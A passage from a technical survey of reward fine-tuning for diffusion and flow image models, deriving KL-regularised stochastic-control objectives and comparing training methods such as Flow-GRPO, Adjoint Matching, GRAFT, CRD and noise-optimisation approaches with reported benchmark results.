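Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. It gives the log-ratio of the two probabilities of a path as

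log( ν(X₀)/ν_ref(X₀) ) + ∫₀¹ (u/σ) · dB_t + ½ ∫₀¹ |u/σ|² dt,

where B is the noise in the controlled process. That noise has mean zero whatever came before it, so the middle term averages to zero and the other two give the path KL. Tang sets out the technical conditions. It is enough, for example, that exp(½∫|u/σ|² dt) has a finite average.

A push adds less to the KL divergence where the noise is stronger, because the noise could more easily have produced the same displacement. A constant push of u = 1 adds 0.5 nats when σ = 1 and 50 nats when σ = 0.1. When σ = 0, any push makes the divergence infinite.

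The formula depends only on the outputs of the two networks along the sampled path. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, derive the version for DDPM, a standard diffusion sampler with discrete steps. The KL of each step is a constant times the squared difference between the new score and the pretrained one, so it has the same form as the pretraining loss.

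### The value of a partly generated sample

The control problem is to maximise

E[ r(X₁) − β ∫₀¹ |u|²/(2σ²) dt ] − β KL(ν‖ν_ref).

Suppose first that the starting distribution is fixed, so that the last term is zero. Let V(x, t) be the value function, the best regularised reward still obtainable from the partly generated sample x at time t. At the end, V(x, 1) = r(x). Before that, the best control over the next short interval h satisfies

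V(x, t) = max_u { E[V(X_{t+h}, t + h)] − β |u|² h/(2σ²) }.

Expanding the right-hand side for small h gives

0 = ∂V/∂t + ½σ² ΔV + b·∇V + max_u { u·∇V − β|u|²/(2σ²) },

where Δ is the sum of second derivatives. That term appears because the average squared random displacement is proportional to h, not h². The expression in braces is quadratic in u. Its maximum is σ²|∇V|²/(2β), which it reaches at

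u*(x, t) = (σ²/β) ∇V(x, t).

What remains is a nonlinear equation for V, known as a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Substituting φ = exp(V/β) makes it linear:

∂φ/∂t + ½σ² Δφ + b·∇φ = 0.

The linear equation means that φ(X_t, t) neither rises nor falls on average along uncontrolled paths. Its value at (x, t) is therefore the average of its final value, exp(r(X₁)/β), over the ways the reference sampler might finish from x. Taking logarithms,

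V(x, t) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(X₁)/β) | X_t = x ].

This is the maximum β log Z from the general derivation of the tilted distribution, now applied to the continuations of one partly generated sample. (Tang's proof covers value functions that are smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial.)

Suppose that the reference sampler always finishes a half-made image A with a reward of 1. It finishes another, B, with a reward of 5 one time in ten and with 0 otherwise. B has the lower average reward, 0.5, but at β = 1 its value is log(0.9 + 0.1e⁵) ≈ 2.8, compared with 1 for A. B's value is higher because a controlled sampler can steer it towards the reward of 5, and at β = 1 the gain in expected reward exceeds the KL penalty. At β = 10 the penalty has ten times the weight, and B's value falls to about 0.63.

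The optimal control can also be written as

u*(x, t) = σ² ∇ log E_ref[ exp(r(X₁)/β) | X_t = x ].

The optimal control pushes each sample towards states from which the reference sampler is more likely to reach a high reward. It is hard to compute because each evaluation requires averaging over all the ways the reference sampler could finish the sample.

One shortcut is to add ∇r(X_t)/β to the drift at every step. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* because the gradient of the final reward is not the gradient of the value function at earlier times. Another shortcut is to exchange the logarithm and the average, which gives (σ²/β) ∇E_ref[r(X₁) | X_t = x]. This resembles classifier guidance, which steers a sampler with the gradient of a separate predictor.

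Tang says it is unclear how good the second approximation is in general. It works well at large β, where V is close to the average reward. At small β it can steer in the wrong direction. At β = 1, for example, it would steer towards A, which has the higher average reward, even though B has the higher value.

### Why a fixed start misses the target

Samplers normally draw X₀ from a fixed normal distribution. If fine-tuning keeps that distribution, training can improve what follows from each X₀ but cannot make the more promising values of X₀ more common, which prevents the model from reaching p*. Training likewise leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, but developers want this because users choose the prompts.

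For each starting point x₀, the best controlled process reweights the reference paths by exp(r(X₁)/β) and divides by their average weight, which is exp(V(x₀, 0)/β). The joint distribution of start and finish is then

p(x₀, x₁) = p_ref(x₀, x₁) exp( [r(x₁) − V(x₀, 0)]/β ).

The tilted distribution weights the base distribution by exp(r(x₁)/β) alone. The extra factor, exp(−V(x₀, 0)/β), is smallest for the starting points from which high rewards are easiest to reach. Domingo-Enrich et al. call the resulting error the initial value function bias.

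For example, a one-dimensional sampler might draw X₀ from N(0, 1) and add independent N(0, 1) noise to produce X₁, so X₁ follows N(0, 2). In continuous time, this sampler has b = 0 and σ = 1. With reward r(x) = x and β = 1, multiplying the density of N(0, 2) by exp(x) and normalising gives the target p* = N(2, 2).

From a point x at time t, the uncontrolled sampler ends at N(x, 1 − t), so

V(x, t) = log E_ref[exp(X₁) | X_t = x] = x + (1 − t)/2.

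The gradient of V is 1 everywhere, so the optimal control is the constant u = 1. Finished samples are then distributed as X₀ + 1 + N(0, 1), which is N(1, 2). The control has moved the mean only half the distance to the target.

The joint formula gives the same answer. Under the reference sampler, X₀ given X₁ = x₁ follows N(x₁/2, ½). Averaging the extra factor exp(−X₀ − ½) over that distribution gives a constant times exp(−x₁/2), which reduces the intended tilt exp(x₁) to exp(x₁/2), up to a constant.

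A sampler that adds no noise during sampling can produce the same reference distribution by scaling the starting noise, with X₁ = √2 X₀. Any nonzero control then makes the path KL infinite, so the optimal control is zero and the final samples still follow N(0, 2), however strongly the reward favours larger values. Most flow models sample this way, so penalising path KL with their usual sampler and a fixed starting distribution would leave them unchanged.

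In general, if noise added during sampling contributes w of the total variance of 2, control alone moves the mean to w/β, while the target mean is 2/β. In the sampler with w = 1, halving β from 1 to 1/2 would give samples from N(2, 2), the target for β = 1. This works only because the reward is linear and the distributions are normal. Suppose the starting noise alone decides whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the reward is higher for cats. Control that cannot change the distribution of the starting noise would leave the proportion of cats unchanged at every positive β.

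### Tilting the starting distribution as well

Uehara's group and Tang remove the bias by training the starting distribution along with the control. Once the control is optimal, a start at x₀ is worth V(x₀, 0), so what remains is to maximise

E_ν[V(X₀, 0)] − β KL(ν‖ν_ref).

This has the same form as the original objective, with V(·, 0) as the reward, so its optimum is also a tilted distribution:

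ν*(x₀) ∝ ν_ref(x₀) exp(V(x₀, 0)/β).

The new factor cancels exp(−V(x₀, 0)/β), so every reference path has weight exp(r(X₁)/β)/Z. The finished samples therefore follow p* exactly. At intermediate times, the density of X_t is the reference density times exp(V(x, t)/β)/Z, with the same constant Z at every t.

In the example, V(x₀, 0) = x₀ + ½, so the tilted start is N(1, 1). The control adds another 1 to the mean and the noise adds 1 to the variance, which gives N(2, 2). Tilting the start works even for the noiseless sampler, where the start becomes N(√2, 1) and multiplying it by √2 gives the same N(2, 2). Shin and colleagues took the same approach with their network for choosing input noise.

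Real image models need a way to sample from the tilted starting distribution ν*, which may have several separate peaks. Uehara and colleagues add a stage before the usual sampling, with its own control problem. In this stage, a reference process starts at a fixed point and spreads until its distribution matches the ordinary starting noise. A control steers this process towards ν* instead, using V(·, 0) as the reward. The fixed start causes no bias because the value there is a constant, which cancels in normalisation.

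The extra stage requires an estimate of V(·, 0), which the group fits by regression on samples from the pretrained model. Predicting exp(r(X₁)/β) from X₀ is correct in principle but numerically unstable when β is small, so they recommend predicting r(X₁) instead. This is correct up to a constant if the reward has the same random spread from every starting point. Otherwise, the error can vary with the starting point. If the reward from x₀ is normal with mean m and variance w, then V(x₀, 0) = m + w/(2β), and the regression on r omits the second term. That term grows as β falls, so the approximation is least accurate at the small values of β for which they recommend it.

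The joint objective printed in Uehara's paper gives the penalty on the starting distribution half its correct weight. Code that followed it literally would tilt the start twice as strongly as it should, so the example would start from N(2, 1) and end at N(3, 2), past the target. Tang's version has the correct weight, and so does the separate problem that Uehara's algorithm solves for the start.

### Making the sampler forget its start

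Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the starting distribution moves the difficulty elsewhere and needs an auxiliary model. They keep the starting distribution fixed and choose σ so that the finished sample is independent of the starting point x₀. The value function V(x₀, 0) is then the same for every x₀, so the extra factor is a constant and control alone reaches p*.

A crude version for the example draws X₁ from N(0, 2) in one noisy step, independently of X₀. Moving the mean by 2 changes the distribution of X₁ to N(2, 2), with a KL divergence of 2²/(2 · 2) = 1 nat and a reward of 2. The distribution of X₀ does not change.

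A usable sampler has to make the same transition gradually. For a model whose training mixed image and noise in proportions t and 1 − t, the group's memoryless noise schedule is

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

For general proportions a_t of image and c_t of noise, the noise schedule is σ² = 2η_t, where η_t = c_t (c_t a_t′/a_t − c_t′) and the prime denotes the time derivative. The noise added during generation is infinitely strong at the start and fades to zero at the end. The result therefore does not depend on the starting noise, and the nearly finished image undergoes only small random changes.

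Running the sampler backwards shows why this works. Reversing a diffusion reverses its drift and adds σ² times the score. In the straight-line case, the memoryless sampler's drift is x/t + σ²s, so the two score terms cancel in reverse and leave −x/t. The backward process therefore shrinks the finished image and adds noise, as in pretraining, until none of the image remains. The resulting noise has the same distribution whichever image it came from, so X₀ and X₁ are independent. This requires the noising process to erase the image completely, and a practical schedule that leaves a faint trace of the image also leaves a small bias.

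In the example, the memoryless sampler has

V(x, t) = [ 2t x + (1 − t)² ] / (1 − 2t + 3t²).

At t = 0 the term in x disappears, so V equals 1 for every starting point. The optimal control is u = 4(1 − t)/(1 − 2t + 3t²). Its cost integrated over time is exactly 1 nat, and the final samples follow N(2, 2).

For a flow model with this schedule, the control is twice the change in velocity, 2(v − v_ref), so

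path KL = E[ ∫₀¹ |v − v_ref|² t/(1 − t) dt ] when the starting distribution is unchanged.

The penalty for a given change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.9, when the image is nearly complete, as at t = 0.1, when the sample is mostly noise.

After training, developers often prefer to generate images without noise, using the ordinary flow sampler or DDIM, a diffusion sampler that people usually run with σ = 0. The group's main theorem shows that, with a fixed start and the reward-minus-path-KL objective, training must use the schedule σ² = 2η_t for the fine-tuned network to generate p* under any choice of sampling noise, including none.

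A short calculation gives the reason. Let s be the score of the reference process and s* the score of the process that generates p*. Since the density at each time changes by a factor proportional to exp(V/β), we have ∇V/β = s* − s. The optimal control therefore changes the drift by

σ²(s* − s).

A sampler built directly for p* would need a different change. Its velocity would differ from the reference velocity by η_t(s* − s), and the drift that compensates for the noise would differ by ½σ²(s* − s). The total is

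(η_t + ½σ²)(s* − s).

The two expressions agree only when σ² = 2η_t. At that noise level, fine-tuning produces the same network as perfect pretraining on samples from p* would. After that, one can remove the noise and still sample from p*.

Other schedules also make X₀ and X₁ independent, including any that adds more noise than 2η_t. Training with one of them reaches p* as long as generation uses the same schedule. The theorem also does not rule out tilting the starting distribution. The paper's statement that all such models "must" use the memoryless schedule therefore holds only when the starting distribution is fixed and developers want to change the noise schedule after training.

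DDPM sampling already uses this schedule in the limit of many small steps, so a diffusion model fine-tuned with DDPM noise needs no conversion, but noiseless DDIM and flow sampling do. The schedule's σ is infinite at t = 0, so the first step needs special numerical handling.

### Path KL and endpoint KL

The original objective penalises endpoint KL, the divergence between finished samples. The chain rule for KL relates it to path KL:

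path KL = endpoint KL + E[ KL between the two distributions of paths that lead to X₁ ],

where the average is over the trained model's finished samples. The second term is never negative. It is zero if, for any given finished sample, both samplers would have reached it by the same distribution of routes. Two image models can therefore produce identical images and still have a large path KL between them.

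When the control and the initial distribution are both optimal, each path's probability relative to the reference sampler depends only on its endpoint. The paths leading to a given image therefore have the same distribution as under the reference sampler, a property that Uehara and colleagues call bridge preservation. The memoryless optimum also has this property. In both cases, the path KL at the optimum equals the endpoint KL, so penalising the whole path adds nothing to the endpoint penalty.

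The table compares the possible arrangements in the example at β = 1. The objective is the average reward minus path KL, and its upper limit is log Z = 1.

| Sampler | What training changes | Finished samples | Path KL (nats) | Endpoint KL (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless, X₁ = √2 X₀ | Control | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noiseless, X₁ = √2 X₀ | Start | N(2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
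| X₁ = X₀ + N(0, 1) | Control | N(1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = X₀ + N(0, 1) | Control and start | N(2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memoryless | Control | N(2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, half of the path KL comes from a change that does not affect the distribution of finished samples. Given X₁ = x₁, the starting point has mean x₁/2 under the reference sampler and (x₁ − 1)/2 under the controlled sampler. Both have variance ½, so the difference in means adds 0.25 nats. Path KL logged during training is therefore an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of finished images. Even with a correct setup, the two can differ when a training run is not at its optimum, and most runs are not.

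The same inequality turns errors in a learned control into a limit on errors in the images. Suppose the learned control differs from u* by a root-mean-square error of at most e at every time, measured along the optimal paths. Tang shows that the total variation distance between the generated distribution and p* is then at most

(e/2) √( ∫₀¹ dt/σ(t)² ),

plus a term for any error in the starting distribution. With σ = 1 and e = 0.2, the limit is 0.1. But for the straight-line memoryless schedule, 1/σ² = t/(2(1 − t)), and its integral is infinite. The bound then says nothing about a control with the same error at all times. One needs an error that shrinks towards the end of sampling, where the noise can no longer hide it.

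### When the optimum is unique and training finds it

A formula for the optimal control does not guarantee that an algorithm will find it. Han and colleagues prove a convergence result for a diffusion sampler with T steps, a known reward and an initial distribution fixed at N(0, I). Each step has its own regularisation weight β_t. If all the weights equal β, the total penalty is β times the path KL.

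At each step, the control must balance the value function at the next step against a quadratic penalty for moving away from the pretrained score. Each additional move away adds more to the penalty than the last, but it may also add more to the value. Let L_{t+1} be an upper limit on how fast the gradient of that value function can change per unit of distance, and let σ_t² be the variance of the noise at step t. If β_t is greater than σ_t² L_{t+1}, the penalty's curvature exceeds the value function's, and the problem at that step has a single peak.

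The earlier example with reward x² and reference N(0, 1) shows what can happen otherwise. If a single step adds all the noise, then σ² = 1 and L = 2, so the condition is β > 2. This is also the condition for Z to be finite. (The theorem itself excludes this reward, because its slope has no upper limit.)

The theorem assumes that the reward and the pretrained score have bounded slopes and that those slopes change at a bounded rate. For a number λ between 0 and 1, it requires

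β_t ≥ σ_t² L_{t+1} / (1 − λ).

There is then exactly one optimal control, and both it and the value function are smooth. The reward need not be concave.

To find this control, the group's algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it starts from the pretrained score and repeatedly applies the update

new control = pretrained score + (constant/β_t) × average gradient of the next value function,

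where the average is over the points that the current control would reach. Once the next value function is known, each update multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − λ. After M updates at every step, the overall error is of order (1 − λ)^M, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence.

A heavier penalty therefore guarantees faster convergence. β_t has to be at least 2σ_t² L_{t+1} for the error to halve with each update, and at least 10σ_t² L_{t+1} for it to fall tenfold. In Han and colleagues' update rule, the control's departure from the pretrained score is divided by β_t. A larger λ requires a larger β_t, so it keeps the control closer to the pretrained score, contrary to their remark that a larger λ may take the optimal control far from it. Faster convergence therefore comes with a smaller gain in reward.

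The required weights can be very large. In the paper's recursion, the limit L grows by a factor of at least 1/λ with each step back from the finished image. Over 50 steps, L is more than 170 times as large at the first step as at the last if λ = 0.9, and more than 10¹⁴ times as large if λ = 0.5. These are worst-case limits, and the true value function may be much smoother. In the running example, V is linear, so its gradient is constant and any positive β satisfies the condition. For a real image model, though, a β small enough to produce a useful gain in reward may well be too small for the theorem to cover. Training might still succeed with such a β, but the theorem would not guarantee a unique optimum or this rate.

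Setting a separate β_t for each step would avoid holding every step to the largest requirement. But then the penalty would no longer be a multiple of path KL, and the optimum would no longer be p*, even with a memoryless sampler.

The algorithm also converges to the optimum of its own control problem, which can differ from p* for two further reasons. First, the start is fixed, so the initial-value bias remains unless the noise schedule removes it. Second, with discrete time steps, the control can shift the mean of each normal step but cannot change its shape. For example, suppose a sampler draws X₁ from N(0, 1) in a single step, with reward −x²/2 and β = 1. The tilted distribution is N(0, ½), but shifting the mean cannot reduce the variance, so the optimal control is zero. Using many small steps removes this limitation, because the control at each step can depend on the sample's current position.

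The proof applies to exact updates of whole functions, with exact averages over the noise, but training a neural network approximates both. For the simpler case of controls that are linear in a fixed set of features, Han and colleagues argue that the optimum is the only stationary point if the features can represent it. They conjecture that gradient ascent then converges at a linear rate.

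## Training methods for diffusion and flow models

The exact optimal control requires an average over every way the reference sampler might finish a sample, and practical training methods avoid computing this average in different ways. Some need only the reward's value for each finished image, while others also need its gradient. Some penalise path KL, several penalise a quantity that only resembles KL, and a few have no penalty. As in the control theory above, time runs from noise at t = 0 to the finished image at t = 1.

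### Policy gradients over denoising steps

DPOK, from Ying Fan's group, and DDPO, from Kevin Black's, treat each denoising step as an action. When the sampler adds noise, a step is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network, so its probability is easy to compute. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, give the gradient of DDPO's objective as

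E[ r(X₁) Σₜ ∇ log p(X_{t+h} | X_t) ].

If an image earns a high reward, the update moves the mean of each step towards the point the sampler drew at that step. The update doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the reward can be any program that returns a number, such as one that checks the spelling of text in an image.

Flow-GRPO, from Jie Liu and colleagues, applies GRPO's group comparisons to flow models:

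1. Add noise to the flow sampler, correct the drift to compensate, and generate a group of images for one prompt. Keep every intermediate state.
2. Score the finished images. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every step on its path receives the same advantage.
3. At each step, divide the current model's probability for the move by that of the model that made it, and apply PPO's clipped objective to this ratio.
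4. Subtract β times the KL between the current and reference models' distributions for that step.

The last item is a squared difference of predicted velocities. A step's KL is |u|²h/(2σ²), where u is the difference between the two drifts. Changing the velocity also changes the drift correction for the noise, so for straight-line mixing of image and noise

KL of one step = h |v − v_ref|² · (1 + σ²t/(2(1 − t)))² / (2σ²).

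For a given change in velocity, the KL divergence for one sampling step is smallest under the memoryless schedule, σ² = 2(1 − t)/t, where it equals h|v − v_ref|² multiplied by t/(1 − t). Halfway through sampling, at t = 1/2, that multiplier is 1, but with σ² = 0.1 it would be 5.5. A β tuned at one noise level therefore restrains the network much more or less at another.

DDPO has no KL term. According to Anil and colleagues, omitting this penalty makes large-scale training unstable, but penalising path KL has given worse results and, with a fixed starting distribution, does not produce the tilted distribution p*.

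Even so, the path penalty is useful. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Both versions raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. On a separate set of prompts, the ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44 without the penalty and rose to 1.03 with it. The pattern was similar when the reward was for legible text, and accuracy was only slightly lower with the penalty (0.92) than without it (0.93).

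The main drawback of these methods is inefficiency. Training has to store whole sampling paths, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of the many steps helped.

### Differentiating through the reward

If the reward is differentiable, its gradient also gives a direction in which to change each finished image to increase the reward. DRaFT, from Kevin Clark and colleagues, runs the sampler and backpropagates this gradient through the sampling steps to the network's weights. Doing this for every step requires either a lot of memory to store the intermediate values of every network call or extra computation to recreate them. DRaFT-K therefore backpropagates through only the last K steps, and DRaFT-1 through only the last one. The objective has no term that keeps the model near its reference, so developers have to stop training early.

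Adjoint Matching, from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, uses the same reward gradient but includes the path-KL penalty. Let J(x, t) be the expected regularised reward still to come from x under the current control, which need not be optimal. The optimal control is the only one that satisfies

u = (σ²/β) ∇J.

One can therefore train u by regression, using an estimate of the right-hand side as the target. To estimate ∇J, take one sampled path and ask how much its remaining regularised reward would change if X_t moved slightly and the later noise stayed the same. This sensitivity, the adjoint state a(t), equals ∇r(X₁) at the end of the path. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

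da/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ a − (∇u)ᵀ (a − βu/σ²).

At the optimum, the average of a over paths through a given point is βu/σ². The second term then averages to zero and contributes only noise. Dropping it leaves the "lean" adjoint ã, which depends on the derivatives of the reference drift b but not on those of the control:

dã/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ ã, with ã(1) = ∇r(X₁).

For a flow model with straight-line mixing, the algorithm repeats three steps:

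1. Generate sample paths from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute ∇r(X₁) and carry it back along each path with ã_{t−h} = ã_t + h(∇b)ᵀã_t, where b = 2v_ref − x/t.
3. Hold the paths and adjoints fixed, and update the network to reduce the sum over time of |(2/σ)(v − v_ref) − (σ/β)ã|².

The regression target for the velocity is thus v_ref + (1 − t)ã/(tβ). In the running example, with reference N(0, 2), reward x and β = 1, the lean adjoint ã is 2t/(1 − 2t + 3t²) on every path. This equals the gradient of the value function, so a single perfect regression would give the optimal control. In general, ã varies between paths, and the network has to fit its average. The optimal control is provably still the only stationary point of the expected loss. Memory use is modest because the backward pass handles one network call at a time.

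Their experiments fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward, with about the same training time for each method. The table gives scores for images sampled without noise. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS v2 is a preference model that was not used in training.

| Model | ClipScore | HPS v2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
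| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Full adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At the smaller β, Adjoint Matching ties with DRaFT-1 on predicted preference and keeps much more diversity. DRaFT-40 has about the same diversity and preference score as Adjoint Matching but follows prompts less closely. With the same objective and the same amount of time, the lean adjoint scores higher than the full adjoint but produces less diversity.

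These models probably did not come close to p*. At β = 0.00008, a gain of 0.01 in ImageReward offsets a KL increase of 125 nats. Picking the best of a billion reference images has a KL of only about 20 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.0016. Since p* maximises the objective, its mean ImageReward can be at most 0.0016 below that of this procedure. Much of the trained models' remaining diversity probably comes from the limited training time. Domingo-Enrich's group presents β as a more principled control than early stopping, but at these settings both probably had an effect.

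### Learning from finished samples

GRAFT, from Anil and colleagues, uses neither reward gradients nor sampling paths. It generates images from the reference model, accepts some according to their reward, and fine-tunes on the accepted images with the ordinary pretraining loss. The accepted images follow a tilted distribution, so a network that learns this distribution exactly solves a problem with an endpoint-KL penalty. The method does this without computing image likelihoods.

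Exact rejection sampling from p* discards nearly everything when β is small, so GRAFT can instead accept the best K of every M images. With K = 1, this multiplies the reference density by M F(x)^{M−1}, where F(x) is the share of reference images that score lower than x. The result is the optimum for a reshaped reward, β(M − 1) log F(x). (The paper has M in place of M − 1 at one point, which contradicts its general formula.) If no two images tie, the KL from the reference is

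log M − (M − 1)/M,

or about 1.8 nats for M = 16. It depends only on M, so rescaling the reward has no effect on the departure.

A variant, P-GRAFT, fine-tunes only the noisier part of sampling, and the reference model finishes the sample. Early states predict the final reward poorly. In a molecule-generation experiment with a reward of 1 for stable molecules and 0 otherwise, the remaining variance in the reward was 0.134 given only the starting noise, 0.131 halfway through, and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. But noisier distributions are smoother and easier to learn, so an intermediate stopping point can work best. P-GRAFT loses some reward because it does not select among the ways the reference model might finish a given sample. On Stable Diffusion 2, the approach still raised VQAScore, a measure of how well images match their prompts, by 8.81% relative to the base model, and did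 better than policy gradients.

Other methods generate new images from the model as it trains. DiffusionNFT, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) and Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) keep only the finished images, mix each with fresh noise at a random diffusion time, and compute their loss on the mixture. They can generate images with a fast noiseless sampler because they don't need the probability of each sampling step. DiffusionNFT derives a change in velocity that steers samples towards high-reward regions.

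CRD starts from the same formula for the reward as DPO, in which the unknown term β log Z is the same for every image with a given prompt. Subtracting a group average from both sides removes it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt (24 in the main experiments) and normalise their rewards within the group.
2. Mix each image with noise, and compare how well the current model and an older copy of it predict the known velocity. The estimate of β log(p/p_old) is −β times the current model's squared error minus the old copy's.
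3. Subtract the group's weighted average from the rewards and from these estimates, and train the network to make the two sets of differences agree.
4. Add a penalty on the squared difference between the current and pretrained velocities.
5. Move the old copy, and a separate copy that generates the images, a little towards the current model.

The copies serve different purposes because if the old copy follows the current model too closely, the log-ratio in step 2 approaches zero and training loses its signal. Zhu and colleagues also found that updating the old copy quickly sped up learning but made the KL from the pretrained model large and erratic. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied a text-legibility reward. Step 4 is meant to limit this problem, which also occurs with moving references in language models.

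In step 4, the pretrained model uses classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. CRD samples without guidance, but the pretrained model is much weaker when unguided, so anchoring to that version would pull training towards poor images.

| Method (on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
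|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

DiffusionNFT renders text most accurately in this table, but its images score far below the base model's on general preference. CRD and AWM with guidance both avoid this drop. AWM with guidance renders text more accurately than CRD, but Zhu and colleagues find its images over-saturated. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed. Zhu and colleagues report that it converges significantly faster, and each of their main experiments took under 36 hours on at most four H100 GPUs.

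### What a velocity penalty measures

Several of these methods penalise |v − v_ref|² at random times and call it a KL penalty. A KL divergence has this form, but with the weight t/(1 − t), as in the path KL under the memoryless schedule. The weighted penalty, averaged over the trained model's own samples mixed with fresh noise, equals KL(p‖p_ref) if v is the correct velocity for those samples. Zhu and colleagues set the weight to 1 for simplicity. This overweights the noisy early stage, where the coarse layout forms, and underweights the late stage, where fine detail forms.

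For example, suppose a single feature has the reference distribution N(0, s²) and training shifts its mean by μ. The KL is μ²/(2s²), while the unweighted velocity penalty is πμ²/(4s). A shift of one standard deviation always has a KL of 0.5 nats, but its velocity penalty is 0.79 if s = 1 and only 0.079 if s = 0.1. The unweighted penalty is therefore relatively small for changes to fine-scale features, which may include small artefacts that can inflate a neural reward model's score. Restoring the weight removes this bias, but the weight grows without limit near t = 1 and can make the loss noisy.

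CRD departs from the KL in two further ways. Its estimate of the log-ratio leaves out the time weight, and it samples images from a lagging copy of the model instead of the current one. Its optimum is therefore not exactly p*, although its derivation starts from p*.

### Soft Q-functions

The soft Q-function gives the value of a denoising step, which is the value function at the state the step leads to. The gradient of a good differentiable estimate of this function would give the direction in which to change each step, without a full backward pass through the sampler.

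Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, introduce SQDF, a KL-regularised method that uses a training-free estimate of the soft Q-function. They write each denoising step as the network's mean plus scaled noise, so the estimate's gradient can pass through the step into the weights. They refine the estimate with a consistency model, a network that jumps from a noisy sample to a finished one. A discount factor changes how much credit each denoising step receives for the final reward, and a replay buffer of earlier samples helps the model keep producing varied outputs.

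They report higher target rewards than other methods, preserved diversity, and good sample efficiency when the reward is a black box. Whether training reaches p* depends on the Q-estimate. At small β, a rare excellent finish can dominate the value function, so the reward of one predicted finish may be far from the function's true value. A discount factor below 1 also changes the objective, so its optimum is generally not p*.

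### Tilting the noise of few-step generators

Policy gradient methods have almost no sampling trajectory to train on when a generator takes only one to four deterministic steps. Two groups therefore freeze the generator g and learn which noise to feed it.

This can reach p* because the noise alone determines the output. Let q be the usual noise distribution, and let q*(z) = q(z) exp(r(g(z))/β)/Z. For any quantity f that one might measure on the output,

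E_{z∼q*}[f(g(z))] = E_{z∼q}[ f(g(z)) exp(r(g(z))/β) ] / Z = E_{x∼p_ref}[ f(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] / Z = E_{x∼p*}[f(x)].

The middle equality holds because g(z), with ordinary noise z, is by definition a sample from the reference model. It still holds if several noise vectors produce the same image, since they all receive the same weight. The argument fails if the generator adds more noise during generation, because one z could then lead to images with different rewards.

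Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), from Shin and colleagues, trains a second, smaller flow network that turns fresh Gaussian noise into the noise that enters the generator. At first, this network leaves the noise distribution unchanged. In each round, it produces a batch of noise vectors, the frozen generator turns them into images, and each vector receives an advantage equal to its image's reward minus the group average. Training then mixes the noise vectors with fresh noise and moves the small network's velocity towards those with positive advantages and away from the others. A squared velocity difference again approximates the KL. The approximation is better here than in image space because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so no feature can be shifted at a smaller penalty than another.

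NPO also works for text and protein structures. In a four-step text generator, it raised the average probability that the text was about the requested topic from 0.14 to 0.94, with fluency and variety close to the original's. Picking the best of 64 samples reached 0.96 but took 84 times as long per text. For protein structures, where the reward favoured a varied mix of structural elements, NPO raised the logarithm of the reward from −0.85 to 0.81, compared with −0.29 for the best of 256 samples. The best-of-M formula gives a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference for the best of 256, so NPO probably moved further than that. NPO also kept many more structures feasible than direct fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO, which left none that any designed amino-acid sequence would fold into.

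A controlled test in this work also supports re-noising over path-based training. When the group trained the same noise network with Flow-GRPO's step probabilities, training needed more reward evaluations to reach a given reward than it did with re-noising. With the extra network, generation takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as with the frozen generator alone.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) introduces LeNO, which learns a correction to each noise vector instead of a new distribution. LeNO draws a noise vector z and adds a random step with mean ημ(z, c) and variance σ² in each coordinate, where a network supplies μ and η is a fixed scale. It then rescales the result to the length of z. During training, it samples several random steps from the same z and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

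The penalty is (η²/2σ²) E|μ|², which is provably at least the KL between the corrected noise and ordinary noise. When μ is zero, the random step changes only the direction of z and favours no direction, so the corrected noise is still Gaussian. The penalty is the KL between the learned and zero-mean versions of the pair (z, step), and processing both versions in the same way cannot increase their divergence. The same argument makes the penalty an upper bound on the KL between the finished outputs, unlike the velocity penalties above. The bound can be loose. For example, a correction that rotated all the noise vectors together would leave their distribution unchanged but still be penalised. LeNO therefore maximises a lower bound on the regularised objective, and its optimum is generally not p*.

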